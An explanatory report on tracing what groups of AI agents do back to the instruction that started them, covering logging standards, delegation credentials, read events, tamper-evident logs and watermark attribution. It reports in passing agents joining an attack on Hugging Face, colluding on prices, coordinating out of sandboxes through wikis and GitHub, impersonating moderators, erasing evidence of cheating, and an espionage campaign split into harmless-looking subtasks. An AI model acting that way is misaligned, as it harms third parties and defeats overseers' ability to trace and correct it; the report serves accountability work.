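# Tracing the collective actions of AI agents back to the instruction that started them

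## How one instruction can set many agents acting

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions and carries them out with tools, such as sending a message or placing an order. Agents increasingly work in codebases and markets that they share with other people's agents, according to Anthropic's experimental study *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026). One agent's message can then change what the others do, and the group may bring about something nobody planned. Tracing such an outcome means finding out whether it goes back to one particular instruction and who should answer for it. In a large real case in July 2026, about 700 OpenAI agents joined an attack on the AI hosting company Hugging Face after finding an unsanctioned message board, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra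 and Greenblatt, 2026).

An agent's principal is the person or organisation it acts for. Economists use the word for anyone who delegates a task to someone else without seeing everything that person knows or does, and *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (2026) applies their analysis to AI. Agency loss is the gap between the result a principal wants and the result the agent delivers. An agent population is a set of agents, often with different principals, that can affect one another. An originating instruction is a principal's instruction to an agent that is alleged to have started a collective action.

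### A stopped production line

Suppose five companies each use an agent to buy parts from the same supplier. One company tells its agent, A, to get the supplier's price down by Friday. A has no open order, but it posts on a message board shared by purchasing agents and asks the others to hold theirs. B and C read the post and hold their orders. B posts that it is holding, and D reads B's post and holds too. E holds for its own reasons. The supplier's software automatically stops the production line once three companies hold their orders, so the line stops. None of the companies asked for that. The company that instructed A wanted a lower price, and A's post did not mention the factory.

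### Designed delegation and open recruitment

In designed delegation, an agent called an orchestrator divides up a task and hands the parts to workers that its own principal has provided. Each worker receives an instruction and returns a result, much as a software tool would, and Anthropic reports that current agents cooperate efficiently in this arrangement. They have more trouble working together as long-lived peers without a clear hierarchy. Anthropic's alignment researchers call a system of agents an "AI organization" if the agents have different roles, communicate, and work toward a common goal.

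Because one party controls such a system, that party can keep a delegation chain, the ordered record of who passed a task or a permission to whom. An investigator can use the chain to trace the work back to the principal even if no single worker's instructions look suspicious. Anderson recounts in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* how the hacking group GTG-1002 had Claude break an espionage campaign into harmless-looking subtasks, which other Claude agents then carried out.

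Recruitment happens when one agent's messages or actions lead another agent to work toward the first agent's goal. It is open when agents working for other principals join because of what they read. When agent A openly recruits agent B, A has no authority over B, and B's principal may never learn that A exists. Nobody records a delegation chain from A to B, so an investigator has to reconstruct the link afterwards.

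A few small German wikis contain an unusually full record of AI agents drawing one another into a shared activity. De Marzo, Alboré and Garcia (2026), in *Copying explains the collective behavior of AI agents in the wild*, analysed the edits that agents made there between 24 May and 22 June 2026. OpenAI was testing these agents on timed series of questions, each agent alone in a sealed-off computing environment called a sandbox. The agents discovered that they could edit the wikis from inside the sandbox, and those that had reached the fourth question would write down their answers for those still on the second. Nobody had told them to cooperate. The wikis are therefore evidence that agents can join in a shared activity without anyone planning it, but because all the agents had the same operator, they aren't evidence that agents cross from one principal's business into another's. Anthropic's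 experiments, in which each agent pursues its own profit, come closer to that.

### Routes of recruitment

The simplest way for one instruction to set many agents acting is a direct request. Anthropic put three to eight agents into a pricing game in which they all had the same wholesale cost and each tried to maximise its own profit. When they had a private channel, they began to collude almost at once. One agent wrote in the first round that a price war "just burns everyone's margin", and by the third round they had agreed on price floors. With a request like this, an investigator can identify the sender, the recipient and the text.

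A post on a shared board is addressed to no one in particular, and agents may read it after its author has gone. On the wikis, a username was typically active for about two hours and the agents remembered nothing after their run, but the moderator took a median of about fifteen days to delete a page. A message could therefore recruit agents that did not exist when its author wrote it. Shared memory, a store of notes that agents consult as they work, can have the same effect.

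Copied files also carry instructions, often without the name of whoever wrote them. Anderson reports that during tests by the UK AI Security Institute, instances of Anthropic's Mythos 5 model coordinated across separate runs through public code repositories. Some used accounts on the code-sharing site GitHub that other agents had created, so an investigator who trusted the account name would identify the wrong agent. Anderson also points to research on self-perpetuating prompt injections. A prompt injection is an instruction that someone plants in material an agent will read, and a self-perpetuating one makes the agent that obeys it pass it on.

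Agents can imitate each other without being asked. De Marzo and colleagues found that an agent on the wikis chose an option with a probability close to that option's share of what the agent could see. For example, a page that filled a fifth of the recent-edits list attracted about a fifth of the choices. Current visibility mattered far more than the number of agents that had already written on a page, so an agent that wrote first, or while the others were quiet, could set the pattern for later arrivals. D's hold may be this kind of imitation, since B didn't ask for anything in its post. The wiki evidence is limited in two ways. The logs record edits but not reading, so the researchers had to reconstruct what each agent could have seen, and copying a username or a turn of phrase is a smaller step than taking on somebody else's goal.

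An agent may also react to a change in its surroundings without reading any message. When Anthropic removed every direct channel from the pricing game, the agents still matched one another's prices to the penny through a public listings board. Ma, Shukla and colleagues (2026), in *EAIR*, simulated a customer-service operation in which agents in five roles could each grant a customer credit up to a local limit. In 47 of 60 runs, the combined payments exceeded the organisation's overall cap, although each agent could stay within its own limit. "Recruitment" doesn't fit this case well, because no agent took up another's goal. The supplier's line stops in much the same way, because the software counts holds and has no information about the board. *Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies* (2026) makes the general point that agents can each act competently for their own objectives and still produce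 a bad result together, as when agents in a prediction market herd toward early signals.

Agents may also behave alike with no link between them, and to an outsider E's hold looks exactly like B's. In another Anthropic experiment, 18 of 30 agents that ran on the same model and came online together gave a branch of their code the same name, "mvp-game-loop". *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) raises the same doubt about how agents first converge on a shared board, since they may have had common task inputs or found it independently.

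### Three questions in one

"Who is responsible for the stopped line?" combines three questions. The first is who wrote the request. A wrote the post asking others to hold, while A's buyer wrote an instruction that concerned only price and a deadline. The second is what caused the outcome, and the causes include the holds and the supplier's rule about three buyers. The third is who must answer for it, for example by paying compensation or facing punishment or blame.

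The answers can differ. If nobody had read A's post, A would still have been its author but would have caused nothing. E's hold counted toward the three, but E's buyer may only have decided not to buy parts that week.

Porter, Ryan and colleagues (2023), in *Unravelling Responsibility for AI*, make a related division, which they adapt from the legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart. They distinguish causal responsibility, the responsibilities that come with a role, legal liability and moral responsibility. Their causal sense sets a low bar, because an actor need only be *a* cause of an event and not the sole or most important one. An AI system can meet that bar. On their account it cannot be legally or morally responsible, since no legal system treats AI systems as persons and an AI system cannot choose to act otherwise than it does. If they are right, the search for someone to answer has to end with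 a person or an institution, even when an agent wrote every message in the record. (They also call a morally responsible actor the "author" of an outcome. Authorship of a request is a narrower matter of who produced the words.)

Someone who contributed less to a harm can still be as responsible for it as those who contributed more. Thompson (2017), in *Designing Responsibility*, gives the example of an oil company executive whose failures contributed less to a disaster than those of the workers on the rig. Thompson argues that if the executive neglected a duty, it may still be legitimate to name those failures among the most important causes. A supplier that let software halt a factory without a human check might be in a similar position, even if it wrote none of the posts.

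### Many hands and reworded goals

Thompson's *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials*, written long before AI agents, describes the "problem of many hands", in which so many officials contribute in so many ways to a modern state's decisions that it is hard to hold any one of them morally responsible. It becomes harder when an official offers the familiar excuse that someone else would have done the same thing anyway. Thompson points out that if the excuse works for one official, it works for all the others, and then nobody is responsible. Every buyer whose agent held could make the same excuse to the supplier.

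The philosophers Braham and van Hees distinguish two situations that the phrase covers. In a responsibility void, none of the people whose actions combined to produce the outcome is responsible for it. In fragmented responsibility, at least some of them are responsible, but for different features of it. The supplier example looks more like fragmentation, because A's buyer might be responsible for the call to hold and the supplier for the automatic stop, with neither responsible for the whole outcome.

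AI agents involve additional parties who do not appear on the message board. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) observes that different parties develop, deploy and operate an agent, so none has a complete view of the risk, and that some providers of the tools agents use fall outside the main categories of the EU's AI Act. Checking agents one at a time does not solve this. Alqithami (2025) notes in *Adaptive Accountability in Networked Multi-Agent Systems* that small errors by individual agents can add up to large effects that isolated audits miss.

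Agents also restate a task when they pass it on, which makes the original instruction harder to trace. The buyer's "Get the price down by Friday" became "hold your orders" in A's post, and B then posted only that it was holding. The text D acted on contained neither the price nor the deadline, so a search of D's records for the buyer's words would find nothing.

In one of Ma and colleagues' experimental workflows, a finance manager personally leans toward an 18% discount that the pricing committee has not approved. The first summary misstated how tentative this was in 93.8% of cases, but it never misstated the scope of the deal. In about a quarter of runs, the final email to the customer was wrong about whether the discount had been approved or submitted for approval. An investigator tracing a request from step to step may therefore do better to follow its subject than its conditions.

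A condition can also stay in the text but no longer be treated as binding. *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) starts with cases in which a reviewer had correctly identified a requirement that had to be met before an action could go ahead, such as a security approval. Handoffs that carried the requirement over directly preserved it every time. After repeated compression, 97.2% of handoffs had weakened or lost it, sometimes by calling the missing approval a formality. The model simulated the successive steps within a single response, so the figure does not measure what happens when separate agents pass a message along.

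*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives a formula for longer chains. If each handoff loses a share ε of the principal's intent, the loss after k handoffs is 1 − (1 − ε)ᵏ. At 3% per handoff, the loss is about 14% after five handoffs and 26% after ten. The 3% is an assumption, and a uniform loss fits poorly with Ma and colleagues' results, where the hedge mostly disappeared at the first step while the scope stayed nearly intact.

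### How far back an origin can lie

Even with a complete record, it is unclear how far back to trace the action. A's post is the first text that mentions holding orders. Before it came the buyer's prompt, which set the goal and the deadline. Before that, the operator, the company that configures and runs the agent, chose A's standing instructions (the system prompt) and connected A to a board that other buyers' agents read. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) counts the system prompt and the user's prompt as separate instructions, and also includes the text that the model generates and anything it receives from tools or other agents.

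Training happened even earlier, and it may have made A inclined to ask for help or B inclined to give it. Anderson reports that OpenAI believes training models to work under an orchestrator played an important part in making its agents defer to other agents. Researchers can't test such a claim with logs alone. According to the news site The Decoder, the evaluation group METR has said that ablation tests would help, in which researchers remove parts of the training data and study how the model's behaviour changes.

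*Legal Responsibilities Using Autonomous Agents For Artificial Intelligence* (2026) casts doubt on whether a chain of responsibility among many agents has a single end. This need not matter for establishing authorship, since the investigator can stop at the first text that contains the request to hold. Deciding who is accountable requires a different stopping point. Thompson's test is whether a person could have done otherwise, and ignorance is no excuse if the person should have known that such mistakes were probable. In the supplier's case, the relevant questions are what A's buyer could have expected a purchasing agent to do with a deadline, and what the operator knew about the board when it connected A.

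## What to record: logs, identities and delegation chains

To find out why B held its order, an investigator needs records made while the agents were running. An agent may remember nothing once its run is over, as on the German wikis, and a model can answer the same question differently the second time. The records also have to share identifiers. If A's operator logs a message as "message 4" and the board logs it as "post 17", an investigator can match the two entries only by comparing texts and times.

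The table below lists what to store, with A as the example.

| What to store | Entry for A |
|---|---|
| Agent identity | The individual run of A, its model version and its system prompt |
| Principal | The company, and the buyer who gave the instruction |
| Instruction identifier | A number for "Get the price down by Friday" |
| Permissions | A may request quotes and post on the board |
| Messages written | The post asking others to hold, with its number and full text |
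| Messages read | The posts that A's model had in front of it when it wrote |
| Tool calls | The call that published the post, and the board's reply |
| Time | When each step began and ended |

An account name isn't enough to identify an agent, because a company may run many copies under one account. The log also has to record the permissions an agent had when it acted, because an operator may change them after an incident.

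The instruction identifier helps when agents reword a task. If A's software attaches the same identifier to the instruction and to everything A does in response, an investigator can trace the post back to the buyer without searching for matching text.

### How distributed tracing works

Engineers use distributed tracing to follow one request through many programs. When a customer orders something from an online shop, for example, one program may check the stock while another charges the card. A trace is the linked record of all the steps in the request. Each step is recorded as a span, which has a name, a start time, an end time and its own identifier. The whole trace also has an identifier.

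In the supplier example, tracing would work like this:

1. The buyer's instruction arrives. A's software creates a trace identifier and opens a span for the whole task.
2. A asks its model what to do. The software opens another span and records the first one as its parent.
3. A publishes its post. The software opens a span for this call and sends the trace identifier and the span's identifier to the board along with the post.
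4. The board's software opens its own span under the same trace identifier, with A's call as the parent.

Someone who later collects the spans can join each one to its parent and see the whole request as a tree.

This works across companies only if their software passes the identifiers on in the same format. The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which sets standards for the web, defined one in W3C's *Trace Context* (2021), which is still the current recommendation. The identifiers travel in a line of technical information, the `traceparent` header, that accompanies a web request. Dapr's *W3C trace context overview* gives this example:

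`00-0af7651916cd43dd8448eb211c80319c-b7ad6b7169203331-01`

The header's first two digits give the version of the format. The rest contains the trace identifier, the identifier of the calling span, and a flag that shows whether the caller may have recorded the step. The monitoring company Dash0 explains that the trace identifier stays the same throughout, while the span identifier changes at every boundary between programs. When a request arrives without a trace identifier, Dapr creates a new one, so a single program that drops the header splits the record in two. A company may also restart the trace on purpose for requests from outside its network, since it has no reason to trust their identifiers.

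The header identifies a request but has no field for the person behind it. A companion header, `baggage`, can hold any labels a company chooses, including an instruction number. Every program that later handles the request can read those labels, so a company would be unlikely to put its buyer's name there.

A parent span suits a call, in which one step starts another, but it is a poor fit for work that waits in a queue until another program picks it up. In that case, according to Dash0, the message itself has to carry the trace context. Span links then connect the two pieces of work. A link points from one span to another, which may be in a different trace, without making either the other's parent. One span can have many links, so B's decision to hold could link to every post B had read.

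### What OpenTelemetry covers

OpenTelemetry is an open-source project that publishes common formats for monitoring data, including span links. Its semantic conventions standardize the names of operations and fields so that one company's tools can interpret another's records. According to the database company Greptime (2026), the conventions for AI expanded to cover tool calls over the Model Context Protocol in version 1.39, document retrieval in version 1.40, and whole workflows in version 1.41.

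In June 2026 the project moved these conventions to their own repository. *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* (Wang, 2026) reported that they still had "Development" status and no official release on 21 August. Field names can still change, so logs should include the version of the conventions they follow. By that date the conventions had operations for creating and invoking an agent, planning, running a tool, retrieving documents and using a memory store. The software that runs the agent has to produce the spans for these operations, and the spans do not expose a model's private reasoning.

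OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* has fields for an agent's identifier, name, version and conversation, but none for the agent's principal, so an operator would have to add a custom field to record it.

Recording the text that an agent reads and writes is optional. Under OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans*, software records system instructions and messages only if the operator opts in. With the default settings, B's log would show that B called its model at 10:15 and how many tokens (word fragments) it sent, but not that they included A's post. If B's operator had opted in, the log would contain the whole history that B's software sent to the model, including whatever the board returned. An investigator could then search it for A's post, although the conventions allow software to shorten the messages it stores.

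Logs of retrieval and memory operations come closer to a record of reading. A contributor to the project, nagkumar91, proposed a package for the memory software Mem0 that logs every search as a `search_memory` span. Such a span proves that B looked something up, but it identifies what B found only if it also lists the notes returned.

### Credentials that name both the agent and its principal

Traces show the order of events but not who authorised them. To find out who did, an investigator can use the credentials an agent presents when it calls another program. OAuth is the standard behind most buttons that let one website use a person's account on another. A January 2020 extension, OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange (RFC 8693), lets a program obtain a credential that names both the person and whoever is acting for them.

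In the exchange, A sends an authorisation server two tokens, one representing the buyer and one representing A. The server checks whether A may act for this buyer. If so, it issues a new token in which the `sub` (subject) claim names the buyer and the `act` (actor) claim names A.

Suppose A then hands part of the job to a pricing agent that the same company runs. The pricing agent repeats the exchange, using the token it got from A, and the server nests the earlier actor inside the new one:

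```
{
  "sub": "buyer-at-company-A",
  "act": {
    "sub": "pricing-agent",
    "act": { "sub": "agent-A" }
  }
}
```

The outermost `act` claim identifies the current actor, and earlier actors are nested inside it. Reading the claims from the inside out gives the delegation chain. Of these actors, a program that receives the token may consider only the current one when deciding whether to grant access. The earlier ones are included for information. The standard also permits impersonation, in which the new token names only the buyer. A log of impersonation tokens doesn't show whether the buyer or the agent acted, so operators who want traceable agents should avoid impersonation. Operators should log the claims rather than the token itself, because anyone who steals a valid token may be able to use it.

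Several proposals would extend this to agents that meet on the open internet. *IDs for AI Systems* (Chan et al., 2024) suggests giving each instance of an AI system, such as a single chat session, its own identifier. Anyone dealing with the instance could look up information about it, and investigators would know whom to contact after an incident. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South et al., 2025) builds on OAuth with separate tokens for the user, the agent and the delegation between them. The delegation token specifies what the agent may do on the user's behalf.

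In a post for the *Berkeley Technology Law Journal*, Srinivasan notes that the US standards institute NIST made agent identity a research priority in February 2026. She argues that without verifiable identities, even perfect logs can't connect a harmful action to the responsible party.

However, credentials would not reveal A's influence on B. B had its own buyer's permission to hold its order, so its delegation chain is complete and correct without including A. An investigator who relied on credentials alone would conclude that each hold began with the company that placed the order.

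### What MCP and A2A messages carry

Many agents reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic introduced. The current version dates from 28 July 2026, and the maintainers plan to release the next on 30 March 2027. MCP's *Overview* (2026) reserves a place in each message for W3C trace identifiers. These are optional, but software that includes them must use the W3C format. A client should normally give its name and version, but the protocol does not verify these, and the specification warns against relying on them for security decisions.

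MCP's request numbers are of little help in an investigation. A number only has to differ from those of the same sender's unanswered requests, so the same number can recur in a long log. Earlier versions had a session identifier, which an investigator could use to group an agent's calls, but Model Context Protocol (2026) lists its removal as a major change in July. A server may no longer treat an open connection as one conversation. Operators who want to group calls now need trace identifiers, or explicit references that the client passes with each request.

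The Agent2Agent protocol (A2A) lets one agent delegate work to another. Google published it in April 2025, and version 1.0 became final on 12 March 2026, according to Ghumare's *A2A v1.0* (2026). Every A2A message has an identifier. A message can also name the task and conversation it belongs to and list other tasks it refers to. The sender field records only whether the message came from the client or the agent serving it.

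Two features of A2A could mislead an investigator. First, its messages do not identify the user or the client. A2A's 2025 guidance for businesses leaves identity to the HTTP headers sent with each message and recommends sending trace identifiers there too, so a company that archives the messages but discards the headers loses both. Second, the serving agent decides which messages to keep in a task's history and may omit those sent before the task existed, so the history cannot replace a log.

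Version 1.0 of the protocol added signed agent cards, according to the Agentic AI Foundation, which now hosts it. An agent card is a public file that describes an agent and how to reach it, and the signature lets others verify whose it is. By design, a client can't see what happens inside the other agent. Ghumare explains that the client gets the card, a task number and the states that the task passes through, but not the other agent's tools, memory or plan. Anyone investigating across two companies therefore needs both to cooperate.

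Some operators fill the gaps with middleware. Solace's *Agent-to-Agent Protocol* documents a message broker, a program that relays messages between agents. The broker attaches a user identifier and a trace identifier to every message, and keeps the same trace identifier each time it passes the task on. This works for messages that go through the broker.

### The missing read event

All of these methods follow calls, and A never calls B. It calls the board, which stores the post, and the call is over. B calls the board an hour later and starts a trace of its own. In an ordinary log, the morning would look like this:

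| Time | Log entry | Trace |
|---|---|---|
| 09:00 | A receives instruction 1 from its buyer | T1 |
| 09:04 | A publishes post 17 | T1 |
| 10:15 | B fetches the latest posts | T2 |
| 10:16 | B holds its order | T2 |
| 10:17 | B publishes post 18 | T2 |
| 11:30 | D fetches the latest posts | T3 |
| 11:31 | D holds its order | T3 |

Nothing in the log connects T2 to T1. An investigator can see that B opened the board after A posted, but the board may have shown B forty other posts, or only the newest ten. De Marzo and colleagues had the same problem with the wikis.

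A read event fills the gap. It is a log entry that names the message an agent has just read and where the message came from. B's entry for 10:15 would change as follows:

| Field | Without a read event | With a read event |
|---|---|---|
| Agent and run | B, run 6 | B, run 6 |
| Principal | Company B | Company B |
| Action | Fetch latest posts | Read message |
| Source message | – | Post 17 |
| Source author | – | A, run 3 |
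| Source trace | – | T1, at the span that published post 17 |
| Fingerprint of the text | – | 9c41… |
| Trace | T2 | T2 |

D's entry for 11:30 would name post 18 and trace T2 in the same way. The investigator could then go from D's hold to post 18, then to B's run and post 17, and then to instruction 1. The investigator could also tell whether D had read A's original post or only B's. Because each entry names an earlier one, the order of events is certain even if the companies' clocks differ.

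The software that runs the agent should write the read event, since a model's own account of what it has read may be wrong. It should write the event when a text enters the model's input, not when the program downloads it, because a program may download a page and pass on only part. The fingerprint, a short code computed from the text, changes if anyone edits the post, so the investigator can check that B saw the version now on the board.

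If B's software condenses forty posts into a paragraph before the model sees them, the read event should list all forty. If B saves a note to a shared memory, the note should include the numbers of the posts it is based on, or the chain will break again when another agent reads the note.

The board has to store A's trace identifier with the post and give it to every reader. An ordinary span link can then record the connection, so the companies would not need a new tracing system, though they would have to agree to log reading as an event.

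W3C has had a vocabulary for this since 2013. Its PROV standard describes where things come from in terms of entities (such as a post), activities (such as a run) and agents. "Agent" here means anyone or anything that bears some responsibility for an activity, whether a person, an organisation or a program. In simplified notation, the supplier example begins:

```
actedOnBehalfOf(agent-A, buyer-A)
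wasAssociatedWith(run-A, agent-A, instruction-1)
wasGeneratedBy(post-17, run-A)
used(run-B, post-17)
wasGeneratedBy(post-18, run-B)
used(run-D, post-18)
```

The fourth and sixth lines are the read events. PROV also has a stronger relation, `wasDerivedFrom`, which would assert that post 18 was derived from post 17. Logging software should not record that relation automatically, because a read event proves only that B read A's post, and B might have held its order for some other reason. If E's log contained no read events, that would suggest E acted independently, provided that its software logged everything it read. PROV only supplies the terms, so somebody still has to log each read when it happens.

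### Legal duties to keep logs

The EU's AI Act requires logs for high-risk systems, a category that includes AI used in hiring and credit scoring. Article 12 requires these systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must cover events relevant to identifying risks and major modifications, and to monitoring the system in use. Article 19 requires providers to keep the logs they control for at least six months, and Article 26(6) sets the same minimum for deployers, the organisations that use the system. Other laws, particularly data protection law, can change this period.

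These duties do not apply yet. They were due to start in August 2026 for most high-risk uses, but the Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them, as *The National Law Review* reported that month. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses the Act lists, such as hiring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products already covered by EU safety laws, such as machinery and medical devices.

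Even then, the Act would probably not help the supplier. Buying parts is not on the list of high-risk uses, so the five companies would have no duty under these articles to keep their agents' logs. The message board might be neither a provider nor a deployer of an AI system. Article 12 also specifies little of what logs must contain. It requires specific entries only for systems that identify people remotely from bodily features, such as face recognition systems, whose logs must include the input that led to a match. For other high-risk systems, it does not expressly require a record of the messages an agent read.

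Six months may also be too short a time to keep logs. By the time an old post does harm, the operator of the agent that wrote it may have deleted the log with the originating instruction, while the logs of the agents that joined last are still intact.

Singapore published its Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI in January 2026, and Srinivasan describes it as the first government framework aimed specifically at such systems. It asks organisations to limit what their agents can do, to give agents identities that link them to an accountable person or department, and to monitor them after deployment. A company that followed it would have, for its own agents, much of what the first table lists, but the framework is voluntary and can't oblige a rival company to do the same.

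### What logging costs

Full logs take up a lot of space because an agent normally sends its whole history to the model at every step. If each step adds 1,000 tokens, the inputs over 100 steps total 1,000 × (1 + 2 + … + 100), or 5.05 million tokens, although the history contains only 100,000. Software can avoid most of the repetition by storing each message once and referring to it by number.

Monitoring systems often save space by keeping only a sample of traces. That is reasonable for measuring how fast a website responds, but when tracing agents' actions, a discarded trace might contain the originating instruction. An operator could sample routine steps and still keep every instruction, delegation, published message and read event. These entries are small if they contain identifiers instead of full texts.

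Privacy is harder to protect. OpenTelemetry warns that recorded messages are likely to contain personal information, which is a good reason to leave them out by default. Wang recommends that before companies turn recording on, they decide what to filter out, how long to keep the rest and who may see it. One way to protect privacy and still allow later investigation is to keep identifiers and fingerprints for years but delete the texts much sooner. An investigator who obtains a copy of A's post elsewhere can then check it against the fingerprint. The fingerprint can't restore a text once every copy has been deleted. An outsider could also guess a short message by computing fingerprints for likely wordings, unless the operator mixes in a secret key.

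A's log might also reveal the highest price that its company would pay, which neither the supplier nor the other buyers should learn. Five competing buyers who routinely exchanged such logs could violate competition law by sharing their purchasing plans. Read events need not reveal any of this. B's operator only has to store the identifier T1, without knowing what it refers to. If something goes wrong, a court or a neutral investigator can ask A's operator to open T1 and show only the relevant entries. However, A should use a new reference for each post, or its competitors could link its posts by their shared trace identifier.

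A company that keeps good logs produces evidence against itself, while a careless competitor has none to hand over, unless a court counts the missing logs against it. The board could remove part of the competitor's advantage by requiring companies to record read events as a condition of access. It could also log which posts it delivered to which account, although it wouldn't know whether a post had reached the model.

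Srinivasan would rather have regulators require logs. She proposes recording, for every handoff between agents, which agent acted, what instructions it received, what it produced and which developer built it. This would work well in the case she has in mind, where a coordinating agent passes work to specialist agents from other companies. But A handed nothing to B, so a duty to log handoffs would not cover what happened on the board. The duty would also have to cover what agents read in shared places.

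## Establishing who wrote what when records are missing or false

An investigator often has much less than a full set of linked logs. For example, after the supplier's line stops, the five companies might refuse to hand over anything, and the investigator might have only a copy of the message board, with the posts and the names the agents gave themselves. The investigator then has to work out who wrote each post from its text and from any records kept by other computers.

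### How records fail

A deleted text may survive elsewhere. In *Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board* (2026), Von Arx and colleagues used the edit histories of German wikis to rebuild pages that a moderator had deleted. One wiki saved every edit longer than 64 characters and another every edit longer than 100, so a few pages are permanently lost. Neither rule would have guaranteed a copy of a post as short as "Holding our order", which is all B needed to write to influence D.

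Software may also overwrite a log's oldest entries to save space, with the same effect as a short retention period.

One agent may also use several names. The agents on the main German wiki posted under more than 3,700 names, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026), but nobody can tell from this how many agents there were. Von Arx and colleagues found that some impersonated the site's moderators, so a moderator's name on a message did not prove that a moderator had written it.

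Agents can leave false records of their own work. Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026) reports that agents in the Hugging Face incident put substantial effort into making their cheating look legitimate or erasing the evidence. Outsiders' mistakes can also mislead investigators. An AI-generated summary in an incident database, OECD's *OpenAI AI Agents Hijack German Wiki for Covert Coordination* (2026), dates the wiki edits to spring 2024, two years too early, so anyone who relied on it would request logs from the wrong period.

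Even a genuine text may not show who had the idea to write it. After Wikipedia banned one AI agent, the agent wrote about the experience. Its operator later admitted that he "might have suggested" the topic, Gizmodo reported.

### Logs that reveal tampering

An operator can keep a log in a form that exposes later changes. The usual method is a hash chain, which uses fingerprints like those in read events. A hash function computes them, and finding a second text with the same fingerprint is practically impossible. In a hash chain, each fingerprint also covers the one before it:

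hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁ ‖ mᵢ)

Here mᵢ is the text of entry i, H is the hash function, and ‖ joins two pieces of text. Suppose A's log has 500 entries and the first is "Get the price down by Friday". If somebody later changes that entry to "Ask for a quote by Friday", h₁ changes, which changes h₂, and so on up to h₅₀₀. An investigator who recomputes the chain will find that the results no longer match the stored fingerprints.

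However, anyone who controls the whole log can change an entry and recompute all the fingerprints, and the forged chain will be consistent. Cutting off the last entries also leaves a valid chain. The operator can guard against both by regularly sending the newest fingerprint to an outsider, such as the company that runs the message board. A forger would then have to change the outsider's copy as well. If the operator sends a fingerprint every minute, a forger has at most a minute to alter an entry unnoticed.

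A hash chain can reveal that an entry is missing but can't restore it. To recover the entry, the operator needs an append-only store, which accepts new entries but doesn't let its users change or delete old ones. The agents should have no direct access to this store. The software that runs A can send entries to it, but A itself should have no password for it and no tool that can administer it.

A company can use a Merkle tree to prove that one entry is genuine without showing the rest. Software hashes the entries in pairs, then hashes the results in pairs, until a single fingerprint covers the whole log. To prove that an entry belongs to the log, the company reveals the entry and one fingerprint from each level of the tree, or 20 fingerprints for a log of a million entries. A's operator could use this method to show a court the buyer's instruction while keeping the company's maximum price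 secret.

If A's software records the wrong instruction at 09:00, the chain will preserve the mistake. Comparing logs from different companies is a better way to find such errors. For example, if B's log has an entry for reading post 17 but A's log has none for publishing it, at least one of the logs is incomplete or false.

### What a signature proves

A digital signature protects a message after it leaves its author's system. The author's software has a secret private key and a matching public key that anyone may have. It computes the signature from the message and the private key, and readers check it with the public key. The check fails if anyone has changed even a word of the message. A valid signature on post 17 therefore proves that someone with A's private key signed exactly that text.

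The signature doesn't prove which principal is behind the post. A key is only a number, so readers need other evidence to connect it with a company. That evidence can be a certificate, a third party's signed statement that the key belongs to company A. The certificate is only as reliable as the third party's checks. If the company gives all its agents the same key, readers can't tell which agent signed. A thief who copies the key can also produce valid signatures.

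Even if only A has the key, the signature doesn't show why A wrote the post. A may have acted on the buyer's instruction, the operator's system prompt or a prompt injection. It may also have signed text it copied from another agent. To trace the post to the buyer, the investigator still needs A's log or a credential that names the buyer.

An agent should sign the time, the board and the post it is answering along with its message. If A signed only "Please hold your orders", somebody could publish the same signed text on another board a month later, and the signature would still be valid.

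### Implicit execution tracing

When somebody copies a passage into an email or a report, the logs and signatures usually don't go with it, but a watermark does, because it is a slight statistical bias in the model's choice of words. Most watermarks are meant to show that a particular model wrote a text. *When Only the Final Text Survives* (Nian, Cao and colleagues, 2026) introduces implicit execution tracing, which adapts watermarks to show which of several agents wrote each part.

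A language model writes one token at a time. Before each choice, it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, and tokens with higher scores are more likely to come next. The tracing software changes these scores in four steps:

1. It derives a fixed pattern of numbers from the agent's secret key, with one number for each place in a list as long as the vocabulary.
2. It shuffles the vocabulary into an order that depends on the agent's key and the tokens just before.
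3. It adds the pattern, scaled to a chosen strength, to the shuffled scores.
4. It puts the scores back in their original order, and the model picks a token.

The new scores are P⁻¹(P(L) + κv), where L is the original scores, P is the shuffle, v is the pattern and κ is the strength. The change makes some tokens slightly more likely. Because the shuffle depends on the preceding tokens, the same word gets a boost in one place and not in another, so readers are unlikely to notice.

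An investigator with the key can repeat the shuffle and look up where each token landed in the agent's pattern. Call the value at that place xⱼ(a), for token j and agent a. One high value means little, since any token can land on a high point by chance, so the software averages the values over a window of w tokens that starts at token t:

f(t, a) = (1/w) · Σ xⱼ(a), for j from t to t + w − 1

In a passage that A wrote, the average should be higher with A's key than with B's. Nian and colleagues used 64-token windows and moved them 16 tokens at a time.

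To find where one agent's text ends and another's begins, the software subtracts the second-highest agent's average score from the highest. This margin tends to shrink near a boundary, where the window contains text by both agents. The software keeps a running total of how far the margin is above or below its mean, which makes a lasting shift stand out from momentary noise. It marks a boundary where the total is furthest from zero, if that distance exceeds a threshold, and then searches for the next one. It then assigns each segment to the agent with the dominant score.

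The researchers tested the software on groups of four, five and six agents, all using the model Llama 3.1 8B. It attributed 94–96% of tokens to the right agent, compared with 19–32% for ChatGPT, which was given only the text, and 80–84% for a conventional text classifier. Replacing names and email addresses with placeholders made little difference.

The recovered names were less useful for identifying which agent had caused a failure. In one test on failed multi-agent tasks, an AI evaluator picked the right agent in 54% of cases with the original transcript, 5% without the agents' names, and 26% with the names recovered by tracing.

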